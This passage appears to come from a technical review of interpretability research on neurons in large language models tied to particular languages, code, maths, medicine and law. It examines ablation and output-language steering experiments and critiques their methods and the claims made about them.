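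| Test | Intact | Matching set silenced |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code) | 37.2 to 98.2 | 0.0 |
| MBPP (code) | 28.8 to 91.8 | 0.0 to 0.4 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 19.9 to 97.1 | 0.0 to 1.1 |
| MATH-500 (maths) | 22.6 to 97.4 | 0.0 to 7.6 |

Silencing a random 10% of neurons never lowered any test result by more than 15.9 points. Silencing the 10% that scored lowest across all the domains, as a pruning method based on the same score does, changed these four results by less than five points.

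The models evidently need many of the neurons in these sets to write code and solve maths problems. The ablations don't show whether the models need each set only for its own domain, because Zhou and colleagues didn't test the sets on other domains. For example, they didn't run a model without its code neurons on GSM8K or on common-sense questions.

Wide damage is likely because the score, like PLND, is calculated without comparing one kind of text with another, so a neuron that matters for every kind can be in every set. When Zhou and colleagues selected 6.25% of neurons for each kind of text, on average only 28% to 40% of the neurons in a set belonged to that set alone. At 12.5%, only 19% to 25% did. Most of the neurons in the 10% sets are therefore probably in at least one other set too. Some of this sharing is between the two maths sets or between two other sets on the same subject, but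 code had only one set, so any neurons it shares are shared with other subjects.

General damage to a model can also look like the loss of a particular skill, because one bad token can make a program or a long calculation fail. When Zhou and colleagues silenced a random 25% of neurons in Qwen3-30B-A3B, its scores on HumanEval, MBPP and MATH-500 fell to 0.61% or less.

The random control is also weaker than it appears, because it silences about 10% of the neurons in every expert, while the selected neurons are concentrated in a few experts. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the 10% of experts with the most selected neurons contain about 74% of the selected set when it makes up 6.25% of all neurons, and 62% when it makes up 12.5%, so a 10% set would silence between 46% and 77% of the neurons in those experts. The router tends to send a domain's text to the experts where that domain's neurons are most over-represented,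 so the model probably loses much more than 10% of the neurons it uses for that text. A fairer control would silence as many random neurons in each expert as the selected set does.

*Math Neurosurgery* (2024) removed individual weights instead of whole neurons. It chose weights that mattered for maths problems but not for a comparison dataset, either MMLU's exam questions or RACE's reading questions. Removing them effectively eliminated the models' ability to solve the competition problems in the MATH dataset, but left MMLU and RACE scores largely unchanged.

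This is better evidence of selectivity, although the method deliberately left intact weights that mattered for the comparison dataset. MMLU and RACE are also multiple-choice tests, and a model can still score well on them when it is too damaged to write out a solution. Asking the damaged models to write a summary or a short program would be a harder test.

### Shared computation or shared symbols?

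Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the code-selective neurons "carry mathematical reasoning capability". On this reading, programs and word problems require some of the same computation, such as tracking named quantities and updating them in the right order. Silencing the code set did more harm than silencing the English set in all three models, which is striking because the GSM8K questions are in English prose.

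The other possibility is that code and maths share symbols and layout. The code text came from Python exercises, many of which involve calculations, and the comparison text was Wikipedia articles and translated sentences. Digits, equals signs and short lines are common in the exercises and much rarer in the comparison text. A neuron that helps the model write any of these would have a high share for code, even if it had nothing to do with programming. GSM8K solutions also need digits and equations, so silencing that neuron could lower the score without affecting the model's reasoning.

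The same team found no neurons that strongly preferred quantitative school subjects, which fits this second reading. They searched using only the questions, without worked solutions, so their text included less of the notation that code and maths share.

Zhou and colleagues provide some evidence against the simplest version of the symbols account, in which neurons respond only to the current token. They recalculated the scores using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every sample of text. Two samples from the same domain still shared more of their top neurons than two samples from different domains, by 37 to 43 percentage points, which is 74% to 91% of the original gap. A neuron's contribution to a token therefore depends on the surrounding text. That text includes the layout, so the result doesn't rule out a broader version of the symbols account.

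The format of the text used to select neurons affects which neurons matter. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, silencing the set chosen on general Chinese text lowered the score on C-Eval, a Chinese multiple-choice exam, from 84.4% to 76.8%. Silencing the set chosen on Chinese exam questions lowered it to 37.4%. For maths, format seemed to matter much less, because silencing either maths set nearly eliminated correct answers on GSM8K. The multiple-choice maths set didn't draw on any GSM8K text, so the layout of GSM8K's solutions can't fully explain this result, but general damage to the model's ability to write long answers could.

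The symbols account is the simpler explanation for the results of Armstrong and colleagues, because their comparison text contained so few numbers. Adding sports results, price lists and other number-heavy text to the comparison would remove many neurons that merely respond to digits from the set of code neurons. If silencing the remaining code neurons still lowered GSM8K scores by 16 points or more, it would be much more plausible that code and mathematics share computation.

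Researchers could also give the model a correct solution and measure how much silencing the neurons raises its loss on each number. Suppose a problem says that a shop has 36 eggs and sells a third of them, and the solution contains "36 / 3 = 12". The model can copy the 36 from the question but has to work out the 12. The loss should rise on both numbers if the neurons help the model write numbers, but mainly on the 12 if they help it calculate.

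## Neurons for medicine, law and other subjects

Medical articles and court judgments are both ordinary prose, so they differ much less than Python and French do. Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether models have separate neurons for such subjects. Armstrong and colleagues looked for neurons that respond more strongly to one group of school subjects and found none. Han and colleagues found small sets of neurons that matter mainly for grammar, for formal reasoning, or for reasoning about people or physical objects. Much of the disagreement comes from how the two teams chose and silenced the neurons.

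### Four groups of school subjects

Armstrong and colleagues sorted about a thousand exam questions into four groups: quantitative, biomedical, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. They left out the answer options when recording activations, because in a pilot that included them, the activations clustered by the letter the model was about to choose. They then computed each neuron's share of activity for each group, as they had for languages.

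None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for any group, and about 99% had no share as high as 0.39. Silencing the top 2% of neurons for each group lowered accuracy on that group's questions by 12.1 to 18.1 points more than silencing random neurons did, depending on the model. It lowered accuracy on the other groups' questions by 3.1 to 7.6 points more. Silencing the elementary science neurons lowered accuracy on all four groups' questions.

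The paper's summary of these results is inconsistent with the paper's own numbers. It gives 2.4 as the highest ratio of on-target to off-target damage in any model, but the model with 3.1 points of off-target damage must have at least 12.1 points of on-target damage, a ratio of at least 3.9. The summary also describes the damage from the subject sets as no different from random, which is hard to reconcile with a net loss of 12 points. The data support the claim that subjects lack the sharply selective sets that languages have, but don't show that the subject sets are completely unselective.

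The sets for different subjects barely overlap, but this is weak evidence of specialisation because the share score makes low overlap likely. A neuron's shares add up to one, so a high share for biomedicine leaves less for history. Five of the six pairs of subject sets overlap by 0.0015 or less in every model, measured as shared neurons divided by all neurons in either set. Two random sets, each containing 2% of the neurons, would overlap by about 0.010.

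#### Does the training text explain the result?

Armstrong and colleagues argue that selective sets of neurons form only where the training text differs in its tokens. Chinese and English use mostly different tokens, so training on Chinese repeatedly adjusts some neurons and leaves those used for English mostly unchanged. Questions about cell biology and differential equations share most of their words and grammar, so training on either adjusts mostly the same neurons.

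This explanation is plausible, but the study compares finished models and does not vary the training text. A direct test would train two small models on the same biology and history texts but give biology its own token IDs in one of them, so that "the" in a biology text is a different token from "the" in a history text. If the explanation is right, only the model with separate tokens should develop a set of neurons selective for biology.

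The null result could also be an artifact of the share score. A hypothetical neuron that responds only to enzyme names might have an average absolute activation of 2.0 on those tokens and 0.05 on all others. If enzyme names make up 1% of biomedical tokens and never appear elsewhere, the neuron's average is about 0.07 on biomedical questions and 0.05 on the others, which gives a biomedical share of 0.32. To reach 0.60, it would have to respond to about 9% of biomedical tokens. A score averaged over all tokens is much better at finding language neurons than subject neurons, because a change of language affects nearly every token and a change of subject affects only some. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss relevant neurons and that narrower subjects might give a different result.

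### Forty-six tasks in larger models

Han and colleagues tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on tasks from four domains. Eight tasks were about language, 20 about formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), nine about the physical world and nine about people. "Language" here means skill with English, such as making a verb agree with its subject, not a particular language such as French. They took the four domains from neuroscience, where each corresponds to a separate network in the human brain, although they note that many of the tasks have not been checked against brain recordings.

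Each test item is a pair of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or a story in which Ali wins a competition and one in which he loses it. Han and colleagues used attribution patching to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the difference in the answers. They picked the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced these neurons' activations with their values on that task's altered prompt. The table gives the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points.

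| Neurons chosen for a task in | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |
| All pairs of tasks | 25.9 | 2.5 |

Formal reasoning supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs, so it has the most weight in the last row. Weighting the four domains equally gives averages of 19.1 and 2.4 points. The social result is weaker than the others and could be due to chance (p = 0.074).

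Many of the pairs are variants of the same task. Nine of the formal tasks are arithmetic, and at least five of the eight language tasks depend on the difference between singular and plural. A large loss within a domain may therefore show that two kinds of addition share neurons, which is less surprising than addition sharing neurons with logic. However, Han and colleagues found some evidence for the broader domains when they grouped the tasks purely by how many neurons they shared. The groups came close to the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

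Tasks in the same domain shared 12.9% of their neurons on average, and tasks in different domains shared 3.0%. Random sets of this size would share about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share far more neurons than expected by chance.

Han and colleagues also asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. When they set the top language neurons to zero, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes, whereas setting the top physical-reasoning neurons to zero led to grammatical sentences with wrong conclusions. This is only one question, and to make the effect visible they set 5% of the neurons to zero, 50 times the share in the main experiment.

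#### The GPT-2 and wording controls

Tasks in the same domain might share neurons because they use similar words. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, which has only 124 million parameters. It answered both prompts correctly for 77% of the language pairs but 3% to 9% of the pairs in the other domains. Random guessing would give 25%, and GPT-2 did worse in those domains because it usually gave the same answer to both prompts.

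If wording alone produced the groups, they should appear in GPT-2 too. In GPT-2, overlap within domains was 2.7 times overlap between domains, or 1.6 times without the language tasks. In the large models, it was 3.5 to 5.9 times. Han and colleagues call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but their effect sizes are 0.37 for GPT-2 and at least 0.68 for the large models, so GPT-2's is about half the smallest of the others.

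GPT-2 is a useful but imperfect control because it is roughly 200 to 1,000 times smaller than the other models, and because attribution scores are hard to interpret when a model barely distinguishes the two prompts. A large model early in training, before it can solve the tasks, would be a closer comparison.

The second control grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. Of four similarity measures, a model that compares sentence meanings agreed best with the four domains, but its agreement was 0.39, half the figure for shared neurons. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after adjustment for each measure. However, the domain coefficient was only 0.14 with the sentence-meaning measure, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the other three, so much of the domain effect is hard to separate from similarity of meaning.

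### Why the two studies disagree

The replacement value explains some of the difference in damage. Han and colleagues replaced activations with those from the altered prompt, which pushes the model towards the wrong answer, whereas Armstrong and colleagues set activations to zero. When Han and colleagues also set them to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, the loss within a domain was only 1.5 points for social reasoning, 3.7 for physical reasoning, 6.2 for formal reasoning and 8.5 for language. Losses in other domains were 0.6 or 0.7 points. The damage is still selective, but the figure of 25.9 reflects how strongly these neurons can change an answer more than how badly the model does without them.

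The number of neurons matters at least as much. The next table gives results for Qwen2.5-32B with activations from the altered prompt, weighting the four domains equally.

| Neurons replaced | Loss in the same domain | Loss in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

Armstrong and colleagues silenced 2% of neurons, for which this table suggests a ratio somewhere between 2.6 and 4.7. Their ratios for school subjects are close to that range, at about 2.4 in some models and at least 3.9 in one. The comparison is rough because Han and colleagues did not subtract a random control, but a specialised set of 0.1% of neurons could easily go unnoticed in a set twenty times larger.

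#### Topics or operations

The two methods also select different neurons. Attribution patching misses a neuron that is equally active on every arithmetic problem, whereas the share score would rank it highly for quantitative subjects. A neuron that matters only at the last token before an answer can score highly in attribution patching even if its average activity over the whole question is unremarkable. Han and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by AlKhamissi and colleagues, which selected neurons by contrasting their responses to different inputs. It found neurons selective for language, but its results for reasoning were mixed.

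A model could therefore have neurons that specialise in an operation, such as adding numbers or inferring an emotion, but none that specialise in a topic, such as biology. A biomedical exam requires recall, arithmetic and inference, so answering it may depend on several sets of specialised neurons, each of which is also involved in other subjects. This would explain why Han's tasks show more separation than school subjects do.

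Researchers could test whether neurons specialise in topics or in operations by varying the two independently. They could write calculations about drug doses and court damages, along with factual questions about medicine and law. Silencing the neurons identified with dose calculations should harm damages calculations more than answers to the medical questions if neurons specialise in operations, and the reverse if they specialise in topics.

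#### Model size

Size might matter too, since Armstrong's largest model has 7 billion parameters and Han's smallest has 24 billion, apart from GPT-2, which can't do most of the tasks. There is no clear trend among Han's larger models. The ratio of same-domain to other-domain damage is 6.1 in the 24-billion model, peaks at 12.3 in a 32-billion one, and is 8.5 in the 123-billion one. Applying Han's method to Mistral 7B would show whether the separation exists at that size.

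### Task format

A text's format can affect which neurons a method selects, even when the subject stays the same. Zhou and colleagues compared neuron sets for multiple-choice questions and for free text in six mixture-of-experts models, using the same importance score as in their code and maths experiments. The material covered medicine, mathematics, general conversation and Chinese text, with code as an additional kind of free text. The table gives the percentage of neurons shared by two sets of equal size, averaged over the models and four set sizes. The averages in the last two rows are calculated from the paper's separate figures for each model and size.

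| Sets compared | Neurons shared |
|---|---|
| Same content, both multiple-choice | 67% |
| Same content, both free text | 61% |
| Same content, different formats | 35% |
| Different content, both multiple-choice | 21% |
| Different content, both free text | 15% |

Random sets would share about 6%. Changing the format removes almost half of the overlap, but changing the content removes more. Neither comparison fully isolates the effect of format or content. The two formats come from different datasets, and the multiple-choice maths questions include some science questions. The comparisons between different kinds of content also include Chinese against English, which probably lowers the last two figures.

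The subject of a text affects which neurons contribute most, even within one format. This is evidence of which neurons a method selects, but it doesn't show which ones the model needs for a subject. Armstrong's sets of neurons for different subjects overlapped even less, and silencing them still harmed performance on other subjects.

Format could also affect Han's results. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social tasks use a template with two worked examples before the question. Ablating the physical sets did the most harm in other domains of any sets in the study, and some of that harm could come from losing neurons that help a model follow such examples. If so, ablating those sets should harm the three social tasks that use the template more than the other six.

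### Medicine

*MMNeuron* (Huo et al., 2024) reported domain-specific neurons in models that process images as well as text. It was an early extension of the idea of language-specific neurons beyond natural languages. Later work looked for neurons specific to medicine and law in text-only models.

In *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs*, Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues (2025) ran 100 million tokens of biomedical articles through each of eight models and recorded which neurons were active. In the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, they set the neurons with the highest average activation to zero and tested the models on medical exams, note-writing and other medical tasks. Zeroing the top 1% lowered performance by 20%, and zeroing the top 5% lowered it by 62.6%. These are relative losses, so a score of 75% would fall to 60% in the first case and to 28% in the second, close to the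 25% expected from guessing on a test with four options.

The experiment doesn't show that the neurons are specific to medicine. Like PLND, the selection rule doesn't compare domains, so it can pick neurons that are just as active on news or fiction. Tanwar and colleagues tested the ablated models only on medical tasks and report no comparison with ablating random neurons.

Their comparison of ordinary and medically trained models is more informative. They expected medical training to increase the number of active neurons, but models in the same family had similar proportions of active neurons at each layer. The patterns of active and inactive neurons also changed little. However, they measured this change with edit distance, the minimum number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. Turning 0101 into 1010 takes two edits, although all four neurons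 have changed. Each position belongs to a particular neuron, so counting the positions that differ would be more appropriate and could reveal a larger change.

### Law

Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, did test other subjects. Their tasks were legal questions from China (LexEval), the United States (LexGLUE) and Switzerland (LEXam), medical exams (MedQA), everyday physical reasoning (PIQA), maths problems (GSM8K) and translation. They estimated how much each unit contributed to the probability of the correct answer using attribution patching, with zero as the replacement value. For each task, they chose the top 0.5% of units using training questions, then zeroed those units and tested the model on separate questions.

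The selected units include parts of the attention blocks. In Llama-3.1-8B, the total number of units matches the combined number of outputs from the query, key, value, gate and up matrices, so a gated neuron counts twice, once for its gate output and once for its up output. The table gives percentage scores for Qwen3-14B, one of seven models.

| Test | Intact | Own set silenced | Random set silenced |
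|---|---|---|---|
| LexEval | 68.4 | 0.1 | 66.5 |
| LexGLUE | 70.8 | 0.2 | 71.0 |
| LEXam | 24.0 | 4.6 | 31.6 |
| MedQA | 79.4 | 0.5 | 76.9 |
| PIQA | 87.5 | 0.8 | 84.1 |
| GSM8K | 86.4 | 0.2 | 84.7 |

These losses are too large to come from lost legal or medical knowledge alone. All of these tests except GSM8K are multiple-choice, so a model that knew nothing about the subject would still get some answers right by guessing. On PIQA, which offers two options, it would get about half. A score near zero suggests that the damaged model no longer gives valid answers.

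Silencing random units raised GPT-OSS-20B's score on MedQA from 5.0% to 23.0% and Qwen3-8B's score on LEXam from 14.2% to 43.6%. The intact models probably lost points because of how they formatted their answers, so the scores are an unreliable measure of what the models know. Ranking the answer options by their probabilities would avoid this problem.

#### Is the damage specific to law?

Onami and colleagues next silenced each task's set of neurons and tested the model on the other tasks. In two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, silencing a set mostly harmed only the task used to select it. In the two Qwen3 models, silencing any set made performance collapse on nearly every task. In Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B, silencing most sets harmed performance across tasks, but silencing the GSM8K set harmed only GSM8K.

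They then removed the units that appeared on all seven lists from each list and repeated the test. This removed only 316 of 5,529 units in Qwen3-8B, but 2,055 of 5,570 in Llama-3.1-8B. They report that, in every model, silencing the remaining units lowered accuracy only on the task used to select them. In Qwen3-8B, a few hundred shared units therefore seem to cause most of the accuracy loss across tasks. Silencing only those units could confirm this.

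However, a model doesn't necessarily need a unit that appears on every list. In Gemma-3-12B, all seven sets share 1,310 units, so silencing any one set also silenced those units. The model could still mostly do the other tasks.

The result also depends on how many units are silenced. Silencing the top 1% brought performance close to zero on every task. For the top 0.3%, Onami and colleagues list seven cases in which only the target task suffered. Only one of these involved a legal task, and none involved a medical task. They focused on 0.5% because the task-specific pattern was clearest there, but this choice probably makes the pattern look more robust than it is.

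Even if silencing a set of neurons harms performance on only one test, the set may be specific to that test's wording and layout rather than its subject. The three legal tests allow a better check because they cover different legal systems and more than one language. In the two Gemma models and GPT-OSS-20B, silencing the set for one legal test tended to harm performance on the other two, though Onami and colleagues call the tendency weak. The three sets also shared more neurons than most sets did.

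Shared legal reasoning could explain this overlap, but so could the multiple-choice format. In four models, the legal neuron sets also overlapped substantially with those for MedQA and PIQA, multiple-choice tests unrelated to law. GSM8K requires a written solution, and its set was the only one whose ablation left other tasks unharmed in both Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-3-7B. In GPT-OSS-20B, however, the legal sets overlapped most with GSM8K and MedQA, which the format can't explain.

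A fairer test would select neurons using multiple-choice legal questions, ablate them, and measure how much performance drops on open-ended legal questions and on multiple-choice history questions in the same language. Ablating neurons for law should hurt the legal questions more, while ablating neurons for the exam format should hurt the history questions more.

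## Changing the output language and strengthening weak languages

Researchers can change the language a model writes in by raising the activations of some language-specific neurons as well as silencing others. While the model runs, they lower the activations of neurons for the source language, usually the language of the prompt, and raise those for the target language to their average level on text in that language. Suppose a Chinese neuron's activation averages 0.9 on Chinese text and close to zero on Spanish text. To get a Chinese answer to a Spanish question, a researcher would set that activation to about 0.9 on every token.

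Intervening on the same neurons might also improve a model's performance in a language it handles badly, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for changing the output language.

### Correcting answers in the wrong language

LLaMA-2 70B often answers questions in the wrong language, typically English. Tang and colleagues tried to correct this by raising the activation of neurons specific to the question's language to their average for that language, without lowering any other neurons. The table shows the share of answers in the right language and GPT-4's average grade out of 10.

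| | Chinese | French | Spanish | Vietnamese | Indonesian | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right language, before | 87% | 73% | 81% | 60% | 40% | 79% |
| Right language, after | 99% | 90% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Grade, before | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 3.70 | 4.16 | 2.86 |
| Grade, after | 4.57 | 4.35 | 4.02 | 3.57 | 4.28 | 2.91 |

On average, the share of answers in the right language rose from 70% to 96%. Quality grades rose by 0.51 for Spanish, the only rise clearly larger than the changes from silencing random neurons in the same model, which reached 0.26 in either direction. Tang and colleagues call the improvement in quality remarkable, which overstates it for most of these languages.

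The Indonesian result is odd because the share of answers in Indonesian rose by 59 percentage points, but the grade rose by only 0.12. Perhaps GPT-4's grades depended little on the language of an answer, or perhaps worse content offset nearly all the benefit of answering in the right language. Comparing only the questions that the model answered in Indonesian both times would show whether the content got worse.

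They give a single example of the full procedure, which also suppresses the source-language neurons. They asked the model in Spanish how to manage time better, with the Spanish neurons switched off and the activation of the Chinese neurons raised. The model gave sensible advice in fluent Chinese, although its first word was the English "Time".

### Choosing a language without a prompt

A question in Indonesian already makes a model likely to write in Indonesian. Kojima and colleagues removed this influence by prompting their models with only the start-of-text token. They fixed 2,000 neurons at their median output in the target language, generated 100 texts, and used a language classifier to count how many were in that language. The table gives the average percentage over six languages, including English. Top neurons have higher outputs in the target language than in the others, and bottom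 neurons have lower outputs.

| Model | Before | Top 1,000 fixed | Bottom 1,000 fixed | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

Neurons that are normally quiet in a language can affect the output language more than those that are active in it. In BLOOM, fixing the activations of the top Chinese neurons (the active ones) lowered the share of generated texts in Chinese from 6% to 1%, while fixing those of the bottom neurons (the quiet ones) raised it to 89%.

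The method worked much less well in LLaMA-2. The average for languages other than English, which the model usually writes anyway, rose from about 1% to 25%. Chinese reached 50%, but French reached only 7% and Japanese 10%. LLaMA-2's training data is about 90% English, which may make it harder to get the model to start writing in other languages. The intervention was also weaker, because 2,000 units are a much smaller share of LLaMA-2 than of XGLM-564M.

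BLOOM produced German in 86% of texts and Japanese in 97%, although neither language is officially in its training data. Kojima and colleagues suggest that small amounts of both languages got into the data by accident.

The classifier checks only the language, so a high score doesn't mean the text is good. XGLM's Spanish sample is a list of South American countries that repeats several names. A translation example is more encouraging. The researchers asked LLaMA-2 7B to translate an English sentence about Machu Picchu into "a target language", without saying which. The unaltered model repeated the English. With the German, French, Spanish or Japanese neurons set to fixed values, it produced a recognisable translation into that language. The Chinese version was grammatical but gave Machu Picchu the wrong name.

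### Forcing answers in 21 languages

Setting a neuron to a fixed value erases its variation from token to token. Gurgurov and colleagues instead add the neuron's average activation in the target language to its existing activation, and set the source language's neurons to zero. If a neuron averages 1.0 in the target language and has activations of −0.1 and 0.6 on two tokens, replacing them with the average makes both 1.0, while adding the average makes them 0.9 and 1.6. Addition keeps the difference between the tokens, but it can push a neuron well above its usual level.

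They translated six short questions, such as "How are you today?", into 21 languages and tried to force answers to each version in each of the other languages. The table gives the success rates for Llama-3.1-8B with LAPE's top 5% of neurons, the largest selection they tried.

| Method | Target raised | Target raised and source zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
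| Replacement | 32.8% | 42.8% |

Every method worked better when the source language's neurons were set to zero. Steering succeeded most often for languages such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and German. It was erratic for languages that probably had little training data, which are the ones that most need help. Even when steering succeeded, it could change the content of an answer as well as its language. When asked its name in French and steered towards Korean, the model said that it was called Kim Min-su. Gurgurov and colleagues acknowledge that the quality of forced answers needs more study.

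DiffMean, the method in the middle row, usually steers with a whole activation direction. It adds the difference between the average activations on two kinds of text, here the target language and the 20 others. But its success rate rises with the number of selected neurons, so the researchers evidently applied it only to those neurons. The comparison is therefore between two amounts to add, not between selected neurons and a whole direction.

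For a neuron that averages 1.1 in the target language and 0.6 elsewhere, addition adds 1.1 and DiffMean adds 0.5. This larger change could explain why addition did four to six points better. Scaling the two interventions to the same size would make the comparison fairer. Another alternative is to change sparse features, and Chou and colleagues switched the output language by changing only one. Comparing their success rate with those of addition and DiffMean would require the same model, languages and prompts.

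### Which language the model falls back on

If switching off a language's neurons stops a model from writing in that language, the model has to write something else. Gurgurov and colleagues gave 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B and switched off the neurons for one widely used language after another.

With the English neurons off, the model answered a few questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off too, it switched mainly to Russian, and sometimes to Italian, Spanish or Arabic. When the researchers switched off the Spanish, Italian and Portuguese neurons, the model gave more answers in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Switching off the German, Russian and Arabic neurons as well led to answers in Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. The model still gave some answers in English, Spanish and French with those languages' neurons off. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, but the languages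 appeared in a somewhat different order.

They call this an internal fallback mechanism. The model may simply always give some probability to several languages, so that lowering the most likely one leaves the next one most likely. The fallback sequence also depends on the order in which the researchers removed the languages. Related languages share many neurons, so switching off French and Spanish weakens Italian before the researchers switch off the Italian set. Thai and Vietnamese weren't among the 21 languages, so the researchers hadn't selected neurons for them, which may be partly why the model could still use them. Repeating the experiment in several random orders would show how much of the ranking comes from the model rather than the order of removal.

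The researchers also set the neurons to negative values, −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral-Nemo, because zero had too little effect. If these are gate activations, as the paper's description suggests, the neurons could never reach these values without intervention, because Swish doesn't go below about −0.28. A neuron at −1 adds the reverse of what it adds when it fires strongly. The results therefore show what the model writes when the intervention pushes it away from English, which may differ from what it would write if its English neurons were only inactive.

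### Switching into and out of English

Zeroing LAPE's English neurons had too little effect, seemingly because LAPE finds the wrong English neurons for this purpose. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compared LAPE's 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with the English neurons found by its own overlap method, which it split by whether their average activation on English text was positive or negative. The experiment set the source language's neurons to their average activation over the other languages, and the target language's neurons to their average activation in the target language. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language, averaged over six languages paired with English, with 400 texts for each language.

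| English neurons used | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| LAPE's 61 | 1% | 97% |
| Overlap method, positive average (68) | 15% | 96% |
| Overlap method, negative average | 75% | 71% |
| The 68 highest-ranked of the negative ones | 76% | 43% |

Changing LAPE's neurons almost never moves the model out of English, whereas changing the neurons with negative averages does so in three cases out of four. The number of neurons doesn't explain the difference, since 68 negative ones work as well as the full negative set. Setting the negative neurons to their average over the other languages turns them on, as it did in the ablation experiments. The neurons with positive averages are active on English, and turning them down usually leaves the model writing in English. Doing so has some effect for Chinese (39%) and Japanese (49%), and none for the other four languages.

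The simplest explanation is that the model writes in English by default unless the neurons for leaving English are active. The paper goes further and concludes that the neurons with positive averages are responsible for producing English output. The 96% result is weak evidence for this, because the same intervention also lowered the source language's neurons, and the paper notes that these models often answer in English anyway. The 71% result for the negative set suggests that the positive neurons contribute something. Researchers could measure how much by lowering the source language's neurons without changing the English ones.

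A model can stop writing in English without switching to the intended language. In a separate test on translated sentences, using only the overlap method's single-language neurons never switched Llama-3.1-8B from English to Chinese. Adding the multi-language neurons, many of which Chinese shares with Japanese, raised the success rate to 89%, and the average across all six target languages rose from 59% to 87%. Neurons shared by two languages can therefore help to select one of them, presumably because their usual activation levels differ between the two.

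The paper also reports that its neurons consistently outperform LAPE's at steering into Chinese. In Llama-3.1-8B, using both its single-language and multi-language neurons succeeded 76% of the time on average over six source languages, against 65% for LAPE. With only the single-language neurons, the average was 14%. Even with both kinds, LAPE did better for three of the six languages, including Indonesian, where it succeeded 88% of the time and the overlap method 38%. All these scores measure only the language of the output, not its quality.

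### Can the neurons improve a model's answers?

Mondal and colleagues asked whether the same neurons could help a model apply what it had learned in English to weaker languages. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B on English examples of two tasks, XNLI and XQuAD, then tested them in other languages without further training. In XNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In XQuAD, it finds the answer to a question in a passage.

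During the test, they set the activations of the target language's neurons to zero or to each neuron's average, 90th percentile or 10th percentile on that language's Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the neurons identified with LAPE, as accuracy for XNLI and the percentage of exactly correct answers for XQuAD.

| Test and model | Language | Unaltered | Average | 90th percentile | Zero | 10th percentile |
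|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, Llama | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 79.8 | 77.7 |
| | Hindi | 75.0 | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 75.1 |
| | Urdu | 70.0 | 70.4 | 69.3 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| XNLI, Mistral | Vietnamese | 80.5 | 80.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| | Hindi | 76.1 | 69.8 | 66.9 | 74.9 | 72.4 |
| | Urdu | 66.8 | 66.5 | 67.0 | 66.9 | 65.4 |
| XQuAD, Llama | Vietnamese | 41 | 40 | 31 | 32 | 10 |
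| | Hindi | 38 | 40 | 36 | 23 | 37 |
| | Chinese | 56 | 10 | 3 | 33 | 33 |
| XQuAD, Mistral | Vietnamese | 39 | 42 | 40 | 13 | 11 |
| | Hindi | 38 | 35 | 37 | 22 | 36 |
| | Chinese | 47 | 24 | 0 | 14 | 24 |

They repeated everything with neurons chosen by their own 90th-percentile ranking, which makes 48 altered scores for each test. On XNLI, 40 of the 48 were lower than the unaltered score and 7 were higher, by at most 0.6 points. On XQuAD, 39 were lower and 6 were higher.

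The gains stayed below one point only on XNLI, although the paper describes them all that way. The largest gain on XQuAD was 5 points, for Chinese in Llama, when the researchers took the neurons selected by their own ranking and set each to its average. But the same intervention lowered the Vietnamese score by 2 points and the Hindi score by 4, so it isn't a dependable way to improve a model.

There was little reason to expect raising the neurons' activations to help. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the model was drifting into English, and raising the Indonesian neurons' activations brought it back to Indonesian. A model reading a Vietnamese passage presumably has its Vietnamese neurons near their usual level already, so setting them all to their average adds nothing the model lacks and removes their variation from one word to the next. Mondal and colleagues think that these neurons also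 help with the task, and that overwriting them therefore destroys information the model needs.

Some of the XQuAD losses are less serious than they look. An exact match requires exactly the right words, while F1 gives credit for partial overlap. When the researchers set Mistral's Chinese neurons to their average, exact matches fell from 47% to 24%, but F1 fell only from 74.9 to 74.0. When they used the 90th percentile instead, exact matches fell to zero, but F1 was still 61.6. The model evidently still found roughly the right part of the passage but included too much or too little of it.

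#### Perplexity damage and task scores

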